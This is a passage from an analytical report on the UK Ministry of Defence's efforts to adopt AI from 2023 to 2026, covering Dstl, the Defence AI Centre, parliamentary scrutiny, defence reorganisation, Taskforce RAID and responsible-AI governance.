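In 2023 the ministry promised to set ambitious targets for "AI readiness" by 2025. Lincoln defined readiness as the "tipping point" at which people, processes, technology and data are mature enough for AI to spread from specialists to everyone else. This is a sensible aim, but he attached no number to it, so two officials could easily disagree about whether the ministry had reached it. Cartlidge acknowledged that the ministry was not yet at the highest level of preparedness in every area. The committee thought the standard for readiness would keep changing with the technology, and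 preferred the goal of an "AI-native" organisation, which is no easier to measure.

Parts of the strategy had also quickly become outdated. Palantir, an American data company, reported that other armed forces and private firms were already using several capabilities that the ministry had classed as AI Next. Faculty argued that progress in large language models had made some of the strategy's assumptions obsolete. The ministry's promised two-year refresh was due around June 2024, just before the election. When the committee reported, the new government had not indicated whether it would revise or replace the strategy.

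### Service plans and the Secret cloud

The strategy required the commands and other defence organisations to respond formally within six months. Two and a half years later, the Army was the only service to have published a full AI strategy, which came out in October 2023. The Royal Navy had an "Artificial Intelligence Adoption Roadmap" but kept it private. The ministry told the committee that plans across defence were "maturing rapidly" but gave no details.

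The missing publications are weak evidence that the services ignored the strategy. The ministry had allowed the services to cover AI within other plans and had never promised to publish the results. Copinger-Symes told MPs that Strategic Command would probably publish separate approaches for functions such as medicine, intelligence and logistics, whose needs differ. The committee's complaint about transparency is stronger, because MPs could not establish which organisations had responded.

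The ministry missed the strategy's deadline of the end of 2022 for Secret cloud hosting. Lincoln told the sub-committee that a Secret cloud on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, which would make it only a few months late. But he also admitted that the ministry had too many separate Secret clouds and was still looking for a commercial provider to help combine them. Commercial clouds have more sophisticated tools, which matter a good deal to AI developers. Palantir gave the end of 2024 as the new target.

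It is less clear how much this held back AI. Copinger-Symes argued that developers could train many models at Official-Sensitive and bring them into the Secret environment later. Lincoln said the ministry had given developers access to more than 60 datasets, about a petabyte in all, and had just started to do the same at higher classifications. Faculty said smaller companies still struggled to get their computer systems certified for even moderately sensitive data.

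### Prototypes that stayed prototypes

Witnesses thought the ministry was good at small experiments but bad at pull-through, which means turning successful experiments and prototypes into equipment that the forces use at scale. The main example was the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new ideas from outside the ministry. According to two submissions, very few small companies with DASA grants had gone on to reach a larger commercial scale, and DASA's budget was comparatively small.

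Cartlidge largely accepted the problem. He was pleased that five of the 13 small companies at a meeting he had held in Scotland had received DASA money, but he said that a grant could never guarantee a later order and that he wanted a higher pull-through rate. Lincoln estimated that about a fifth of DASA's spending had gone on AI. He cited as a success Flare Bright, a company whose work with the RAF helps users track their position when an enemy jams the signal. Neither he nor the committee gave a pull-through rate.

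The committee recommended using part of the existing procurement budget as a fund for scaling up successful prototypes. It did not suggest which other programmes should lose money as a result, but the fund would have given Dstl's demonstrators a possible source of money after the research stage, which the 2022 strategy had not.

### Who was in charge

Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the sub-committee, asked the ministry's witnesses who was in charge of defence AI. Cartlidge answered that the Secretary of State was ultimately responsible and that Lincoln was responsible day to day. Lincoln added that the DAU reported to him, a lieutenant general oversaw the delivery of military capability, and the Chief Information Officer kept digital work coherent. He compared the system to a hub and spokes, in which the centre sets policy and standards while each command delivers what it needs.

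In that answer Lincoln, the official responsible for AI, credited the DAU with "championing, integrating and delivering coherence" across defence and did not mention the DAIC, although championing AI was one of the centre's functions. This may have been a slip, but it makes companies' confusion about the two bodies easier to understand.

Copinger-Symes defended the arrangement. He argued that soldiers and analysts need software developers beside them and will naturally want to move quickly and buy their own tools, but that the ministry does not want to pay for the same cloud service or dataset many times over. James Black of RAND Europe, a research institute, had seen the three services sometimes work separately on similar problems because they were poorly coordinated.

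Witnesses disagreed about who should be responsible for AI across defence. In a joint submission, KBR and Frazer-Nash Consultancy called for a senior, named official to bring the work together. Edward Stringer, a retired RAF air marshal, opposed having a single owner for AI alone because he thought that person would produce conferences and abstract talk. He thought the responsibility belonged to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, who could make all three services build towards a common vision.

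The committee broadly followed Stringer. It recommended that the Chief of the Defence Staff lead the transformation of the armed forces, with AI as a major part of it, and that Strategic Command keep AI systems compatible across the services. The 2022 strategy had already given Strategic Command much of the responsibility for compatibility. The committee did not explain how the Chief of the Defence Staff would share the work with the Second Permanent Secretary, a civilian who was already responsible for AI day to day.

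### The Defence AI Centre in the evidence

The committee welcomed the DAIC but doubted its influence. The centre's head was a one-star officer, equivalent to a brigadier and three grades below the service chiefs. When MPs asked, industry witnesses were unsure where the centre was or whether it had a physical presence. The committee recommended that the DAIC have its own premises, host people on attachment and arrange placements with industry.

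techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, raised a more serious problem. The commands had AI centres of their own, and its members could not tell how these related to the DAIC or whether the DAIC could require the services to adopt a particular approach. The strategy had given the DAIC no control over the commands' spending, so a more senior head would not have solved this alone. New premises would have done even less for its authority, though they might have made it easier to find.

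The centre's low visibility also affected AUKUS. techUK's members saw no "centre of gravity" for the British side of AI work in the partnership, and some suggested that Dstl or the DAIC should take charge of it. The ministry told the committee that the head of the DAIC was already leading this work.

Industry also praised the centre. Phil Morris of Palantir said it had "made significant strides" in its first couple of years, and techUK found it communicated its priorities clearly. Lincoln reported that the DAIC was in contact with about 500 companies and that its latest annual AI Fest had drawn 1,000 delegates. He said the event was in its fifth year, so it must have begun before the centre did.

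Progress on skills was slower. The ministry appointed a Capability Lead for AI Talent and Skills in June 2024, two years after the strategy promised a Head of AI Profession, and was still developing the promised skills framework that December. It had moved faster on pay, introducing a scheme for digital specialists that could raise a salary by up to £18,000.

### What MPs heard about Dstl

Dstl barely appears in the committee's report. The section on roles and responsibilities discusses the DAU, the DAIC and Strategic Command but omits Dstl. The committee named it in only two places. One is techUK's suggestion about AUKUS, and the other is RAND Europe's observation that technical knowledge of AI was concentrated in Dstl and the DAIC, while the power to buy equipment lay with the officials who run programmes in the commands. Nobody from Dstl gave oral evidence, and Dstl made no written submission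 of its own.

The ministry's witnesses had said much more about Dstl in March 2024. When Richard Drax, a Conservative MP, asked about isolated pockets of expertise, Cartlidge replied that Dstl tended to be "a singularity" linking programmes in different parts of defence, and so helped to prevent duplication. He expected Dstl to play a key part in a new system in which experts would give ministers a second opinion on whether a major programme's technology was viable before the ministry committed to the programme. Lincoln described Dstl's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on faked images and video.

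Cartlidge's claim about duplication deserved more attention, because if Dstl did connect the ministry's AI programmes, responsibility was less scattered than the committee thought. Black's evidence about the three services suggests that it did not, although he did not discuss Dstl, and in that case the ministry was relying on a safeguard that did not work. The committee also did not ask what had become of Dstl's own demonstrators, so its criticism of pull-through cannot show whether the research was unsuitable or the buyers were unwilling. RAND Europe's remark suggests that the buyers were at least part of the problem, since Dstl's experts did not control the money.

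### Weighing the criticism

Several witnesses sell AI to the ministry or hope to. Faculty had built prototypes for the DAIC's experimentation hub, and techUK drew its submission from members that included large defence contractors and small firms. Such companies would benefit from more contracts, faster clearance and a stronger "demand signal". They also have reason to praise the DAIC, because it is a customer. The committee's claim that vague plans discouraged investors rests largely on such evidence, with no figures for investment lost.

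The evidence for the missed cloud date comes from officials' own testimony, and the lack of a public action plan is a matter of public record, so neither point depends on companies' opinions. Cartlidge's admissions about readiness and pull-through are also stronger evidence than a supplier's complaint, because he had good reason to defend the ministry.

His defence had substance, because AI was helping the Navy to maintain Wildcat helicopters and the forces were using autonomous vessels to hunt for mines around Bahrain. Other programmes were too sensitive to describe in public, so a count of published contracts will understate how much AI the forces use. The committee's conclusion that the ministry treated AI as a novelty was probably too sweeping, but the examples still fall well short of the adoption "at pace and scale" that the ministry had promised in 2022.

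Lewell-Buck presented the report to the Commons on 13 January 2025. Cartlidge, by then in opposition, called it excellent, according to Hansard's *Developing AI Capacity and Expertise in UK Defence* (2025), although much of it concerned his time as minister.

### The government's response

The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's formal reply, *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, on 4 April 2025. The positions in the table below come from the March 2024 evidence, given under the previous government. They show how far the ministry was from each recommendation before the committee made it, but not whether the new government accepted, declined or deferred it.

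| Recommendation of January 2025 | The ministry's position in March 2024 | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|
| The Chief of the Defence Staff leads transformation, including AI | The Secretary of State is ultimately responsible and the Second Permanent Secretary runs AI day to day | A different person in the lead |
| The DAIC has its own premises | The DAIC is a three-way partnership within Strategic Command | No position given on premises |
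| A fund within the procurement budget scales up prototypes | Pull-through should improve, partly by sharing more data with companies | The same aim, without a dedicated fund |
| An action plan sets out specific actions and measures | The ministry has made "substantial progress" on the strategy's actions, and Lincoln will write with details | An account of progress, without a new plan |

The ministry had one other way to help small companies grow. Its Commercial X team, which simplifies buying, could let a company that had won a contract take on further work worth up to £50 million without another full competition. Palantir and Faculty praised the team, and the committee wanted the ministry to apply its methods to AI. This arrangement helped companies that already had a contract, whereas the proposed fund was for prototypes that had no buyer.

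Four days after the formal reply, Lord Coaker, a defence minister, answered a separate question in the Lords about AI research. The Ministry of Defence (2025) counted more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes in that answer, and described the DAIC as the body that held its efforts together. In June 2022 it had counted more than 200 research and development programmes. The two totals may not cover the same things, and neither shows how many projects had reached the forces, which the committee wanted to measure. *Putting artificial intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a later letter to staff from Healey, Knighton and Pearce, still promised to set out "specific, measurable lines of effort".

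## Changes to defence research and AI oversight, 2025 to 2026

On 2 June 2025, two months after replying to the Defence Committee, the government published the Strategic Defence Review, led by outside reviewers. The reviewers wanted the UK to be "a leading tech-enabled defence power" by 2035, a goal quoted in Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025). They proposed that Dstl evolve into a new research organisation. The ministry instead kept Dstl, created an innovation agency beside it and later put both under one director general.

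### What the review proposed

The reviewers made greater use of autonomy an immediate priority. The government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. The reviewers also wanted a "digital targeting web" connecting sensors, commanders and weapons, so that data from a satellite or drone could quickly guide a strike by another service. AI would help analyse the data. The law firm Burges Salmon's *AI and Defence* gives the review's deadlines as 2026 for a first usable version and 2027 for the full web.

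For research, the reviewers proposed two organisations. Defence Research and Evaluation would evolve from Dstl and the ministry's science and technology teams, and would focus on early-stage work with research institutes. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) would find and buy commercial products quickly. According to techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review*, the two would help to set targets for pull-through and report to the Defence Secretary every quarter. The Defence Committee had received no pull-through rate, so even a rough target would have been an improvement. Public sources do not show whether the ministry set one.

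The reviewers wanted the new research and innovation system in place by December 2025, according to *Strategic Defence Review*, a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Resilience Media's *The SDR, Four Months On* reported that in October 2025 two of the review's main authors, General Sir Richard Barrons and Grace Cassy, rated progress on the whole review at three out of ten "on a good day" and wanted a more specific plan of action.

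### Dstl keeps its name and gains a neighbour

The ministry had begun to reorganise before the review came out. In April 2025 it adopted a structure led by four people, including a National Armaments Director. The director's group included Defence Digital, DE&S, Dstl and two other bodies, according to techUK's *2025*. The three organisations that supply the DAIC's core staff are therefore now in one group, which should make it easier to settle disputes over people and money.

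UKDI began work on 1 July 2025 with a protected budget of £400 million a year, as ministers announced in UK Parliament's *Defence Reform* (2025). It combined four units, which Wired-Gov's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025) lists:

- the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA);
- jHub, another innovation team;
- the Defence Innovation Unit, from Head Office;
- Future Capability Innovation, from DE&S.

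In March the government expected both DASA and Dstl to stay separate from the new agency, as Markson (2025) reported in *Government announces new defence innovation body*. It later changed its mind about DASA, but Dstl did stay separate. RUSI's *Same, Same but Different* describes the earlier system as a scattered landscape of hubs, centres and task forces, some of them in Dstl and the front line commands, so the merger simplified only part of it.

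There is no public evidence that the Ministry of Defence formed Defence Research and Evaluation. In June 2025 an MP asked when it would be established. Maria Eagle, a defence minister, replied that the ministry was changing its whole process for science, innovation and acquisition. That September her colleague Luke Pollard told Parliament that the ministry had not yet decided on a delivery model. He added that the reviewers had allowed for keeping the Dstl brand, which he called widely respected.

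The next firm evidence is the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan*, a four-year spending plan published in mid-2026. Its chapter on science and innovation gives the research role to Dstl and does not mention Defence Research and Evaluation. Dstl also marked its 25th anniversary that summer under its own name, with about 4,800 staff, according to its *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*. The ministry may have dropped the idea of a new body or decided that Dstl already filled the role, but public sources do not show which.

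Dstl's place in the hierarchy changed. In March 2025 its sponsor, the official who handled the practical side of ownership, was the ministry's Chief Operating Officer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl): Framework Document* (2025). Under the investment plan, a new Director General Innovation manages both Dstl and UKDI. For the first time in these arrangements, one official below the National Armaments Director is responsible for both early research and the agency meant to get new technology into use.

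| Planned spending, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Core science and technology research | £2.1 billion |
| UKDI | £1.6 billion |
| Dstl's buildings and infrastructure | £580 million |
| Taskforce RAID, a new AI delivery unit | £100 million |
| Project FRONTIER, for AI decision support, and related work | £100 million |

The Defence Committee had requested a fund for scaling up prototypes, and UKDI's budget comes closest to providing one. However, UKDI concentrates on commercial technology and products with both civil and military uses, and the ministry set aside no money in the science chapter for turning Dstl's demonstrators into equipment. According to techUK's *DefTech and the DIP*, around £200 million of UKDI's budget is already committed, which would leave about half of one year's money for anything new.

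### The DAIC's uncertain position

In the investment plan, the Ministry of Defence promised to develop the DAIC as its "enduring centre for AI delivery". This makes the centre's future more secure, but the AI chapter contains no budget for it.

Defence Digital moved from Strategic Command to the National Armaments Director's group in April 2025. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) probably moved with it, but no official source confirms this. The DAIC's official page still describes Defence Digital as part of Strategic Command, which became the Cyber & Specialist Operations Command in July 2025. The page also lists DE&S's Future Capability Group as a source of core staff. A team with a similar name moved from DE&S to UKDI, but it is unclear whether any of the DAIC's staff moved too.

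The DAIC's current name is uncertain. The Ministry of Defence's 2026 web page *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* calls it the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre", but the investment plan uses the old name. The difference could be a mistake, or it could mean the centre has absorbed the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the policy team. The DAIC's page names no head, and public sources do not establish who led the centre in December 2026.

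In November 2025 the Defence AI Centre launched the AI Model Arena, a pilot platform on which suppliers can test their models against military tasks. It built the platform with Advai, a British AI company, and a government investment fund, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the centre's AI Assurance Framework, which includes a standard "model card" for describing each system and a method for rating its risks. It also describes a training package, "How to buy AI", which the centre wrote with the ministry's Commercial X team. The study lists the post of head of AI profession as "planned", four years after the strategy had promised it.

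### A new approach to AI, promised but not published

In their letter to staff on 10 June 2026, two years after the strategy was due to be refreshed, Healey and colleagues promised a new Defence Strategic Approach to AI. Each area of defence would write its own implementation plan in response. The ministry repeated the promise in the investment plan and added that it would set out policy frameworks for dependable and responsible AI. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign of the new document, so the 2022 strategy has been neither refreshed nor formally replaced.

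In the letter's list of actions, the ministry's leaders said they wanted a clear route for turning successful local experiments into tools for the whole of defence, which is the pull-through problem again. They also planned to explore ways to evaluate any supplier's models rapidly with the government's AI Security Institute. The letter mentions neither Dstl nor the DAIC, although assurance is one of Dstl's specialities and the DAIC already had the Model Arena. Both may still do much of the work.

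The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or Taskforce RAID, at the same time. It reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, Sir Richard Knighton, which partly meets the Defence Committee's wish for him to lead on AI. The taskforce works in sprints of six to nine months on four problems: military planning, swarms of uncrewed systems, intelligence analysis and the electromagnetic environment. It is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. Knighton said that it was not "just another piece of window dressing". Coulter reported for the technology news site Sifted that some founders and investors expected the ministry's slow procurement to hold the taskforce back.

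The taskforce complicates the DAIC's role. The ministry calls the DAIC its enduring centre for AI delivery, but it gave the taskforce the most urgent delivery work and the freedom to do it quickly. It lists Dstl, UKDI and the DAIC as "related organisations" of the taskforce without explaining what each contributes. The taskforce might start projects that the DAIC then maintains, but the ministry has not committed to that division.

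Starmer's government ended later in 2026. The Ministry of Defence's website lists the investment plan as published under the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". John Healey signed the June letter as Defence Secretary, and Dan Jarvis signed the foreword to the plan soon afterwards. Wes Streeting held the post by 2 December, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Taskforce RAID was still operating then. No public evidence suggests that the new government changed the position of Dstl or the DAIC, or withdrew the promised approach to AI. Having three Defence Secretaries in six months may help explain why that approach has not appeared.

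### Dstl's WINTERMUTE trial

Dstl continued to gather data while the Ministry of Defence reorganised. On 25 May 2025 the ministry announced the third trial in its WINTERMUTE series, which it described as the UK's largest AI trial across land, sea and air. About 200 people took part over five days at Portland Harbour in Dorset. They included Dstl scientists, sailors, RAF personnel, companies and partners from the United States and Australia. The announcement, *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*, does not give the trial's dates.

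The teams recorded visual, infrared and radar data from naval vessels, ground vehicles, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft as they acted out missions. Dstl curated the data, which developers will use to train and check software that automatically detects and recognises targets. The ministry expects the Royal Navy to gain better surveillance at sea, and the RAF to gain systems that reduce pilots' workload by combining data from several airborne sensors. It named no benefit for the Army, although ground vehicles took part.

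The ministry gave no measured result, such as a detection rate or a count of false alarms, which is reasonable for a trial meant to collect data before the software is developed. But it also did not publish the dataset's size or a date by which either service should have a working system. Like the beach landings that Dstl staged in September 2023, WINTERMUTE is evidence that Dstl can organise large-scale research, and its value depends on who uses the data afterwards.

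### The first report on responsible AI

In October 2025 the Ministry of Defence published its first account of the returns from Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs), the posts that JSP 936 had created. Seventeen organisations had one, including Dstl, the three services, DE&S and smaller bodies such as the Oil and Pipeline Agency. UKDI, then three months old, is not listed, though another organisation's RAISO may cover it.

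The ministry judged its practice of responsible AI to be at a "formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. The most significant problem in every return was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Some technical experts supported the RAISO alongside their main job. This had worked well for a few projects, but organisations argued for dedicated teams, especially in larger ones. They also wanted more consistent contract terms, because those without enough expertise struggled to judge what suppliers were selling them.

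The DAIC and the DAU are responsible for much of the remedy. The ministry expects them to share models of good practice, help RAISOs exchange experience of suppliers, and work with these officers to carry out the report's recommendations. The report contains no list of recommendations, so people outside the ministry cannot check whether they are carried out.

The returns also indicated that more AI systems, and responsibility for them, would pass from research and acquisition teams to operational organisations. Some organisations were setting up coordination groups to maintain oversight during the handover. This would be a change for Dstl after years of prototypes with no published user. However, the ministry gave no number of systems or timetable, so this is a forecast and does not show that pull-through from research to use has improved.

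The report is the ministry's assessment of itself. Each RAISO reports on their own organisation, and officials summarise the returns, which remain unpublished. JSP 936 requires evidence that an auditor could check, but the ministry did not state whether anyone had checked it. The ministry also gave no figures for systems, risk ratings or incidents to support its finding that governance "matches the level of AI activity". Its admissions about staff and skills are more convincing, since it had little reason to exaggerate them. The report does not describe Dstl's own return.

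### Outside evidence in late 2026

In November 2026 a freedom of information request revealed that the ministry does not centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces (Thomas, 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). The finding concerns office work, not weapons, and JSP 936 does not cover low-risk office tools. Leaving the checks to staff also fits the ministry's preference for managing risk locally. But five months earlier the ministry's leaders had encouraged all personnel to use AI, and a policy paper can affect far more people than most office documents. If an AI tool introduced the same error into several papers, the ministry would have no central record to help find them.

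In October, the charity Action on Armed Violence made a broader criticism in *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), arguing that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. The unpublished returns and the closed second part of JSP 936 give good support to the complaint about secrecy. The ministry's leaders had themselves promised in June to reduce its dependence on contractors.

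The claim about weak safeguards is harder to judge. At the launch of Taskforce RAID, the UK government said it would work within "strict policies and assurance processes" and keep meaningful oversight. It also promised an AI Expert Advisory Group that would build on the existing ethics panel. The taskforce's exemptions cover financial and procedural controls, and the government did not suggest that they extend to JSP 936. But it did not publish a list of the exemptions, so outsiders have to take its assurance on trust.

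AI can become less accurate after delivery as conditions change, so JSP 936 requires monitoring throughout a system's life. CSIS found that the ministry has not yet turned this requirement into concrete contract terms, and that its standard intellectual property conditions predate the need to control training data and model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The Model Arena has not been made permanent and has no set process for using its results in later monitoring. CSIS recommended that the DAIC keep running the arena, with Dstl providing secure facilities and helping to design the tests.
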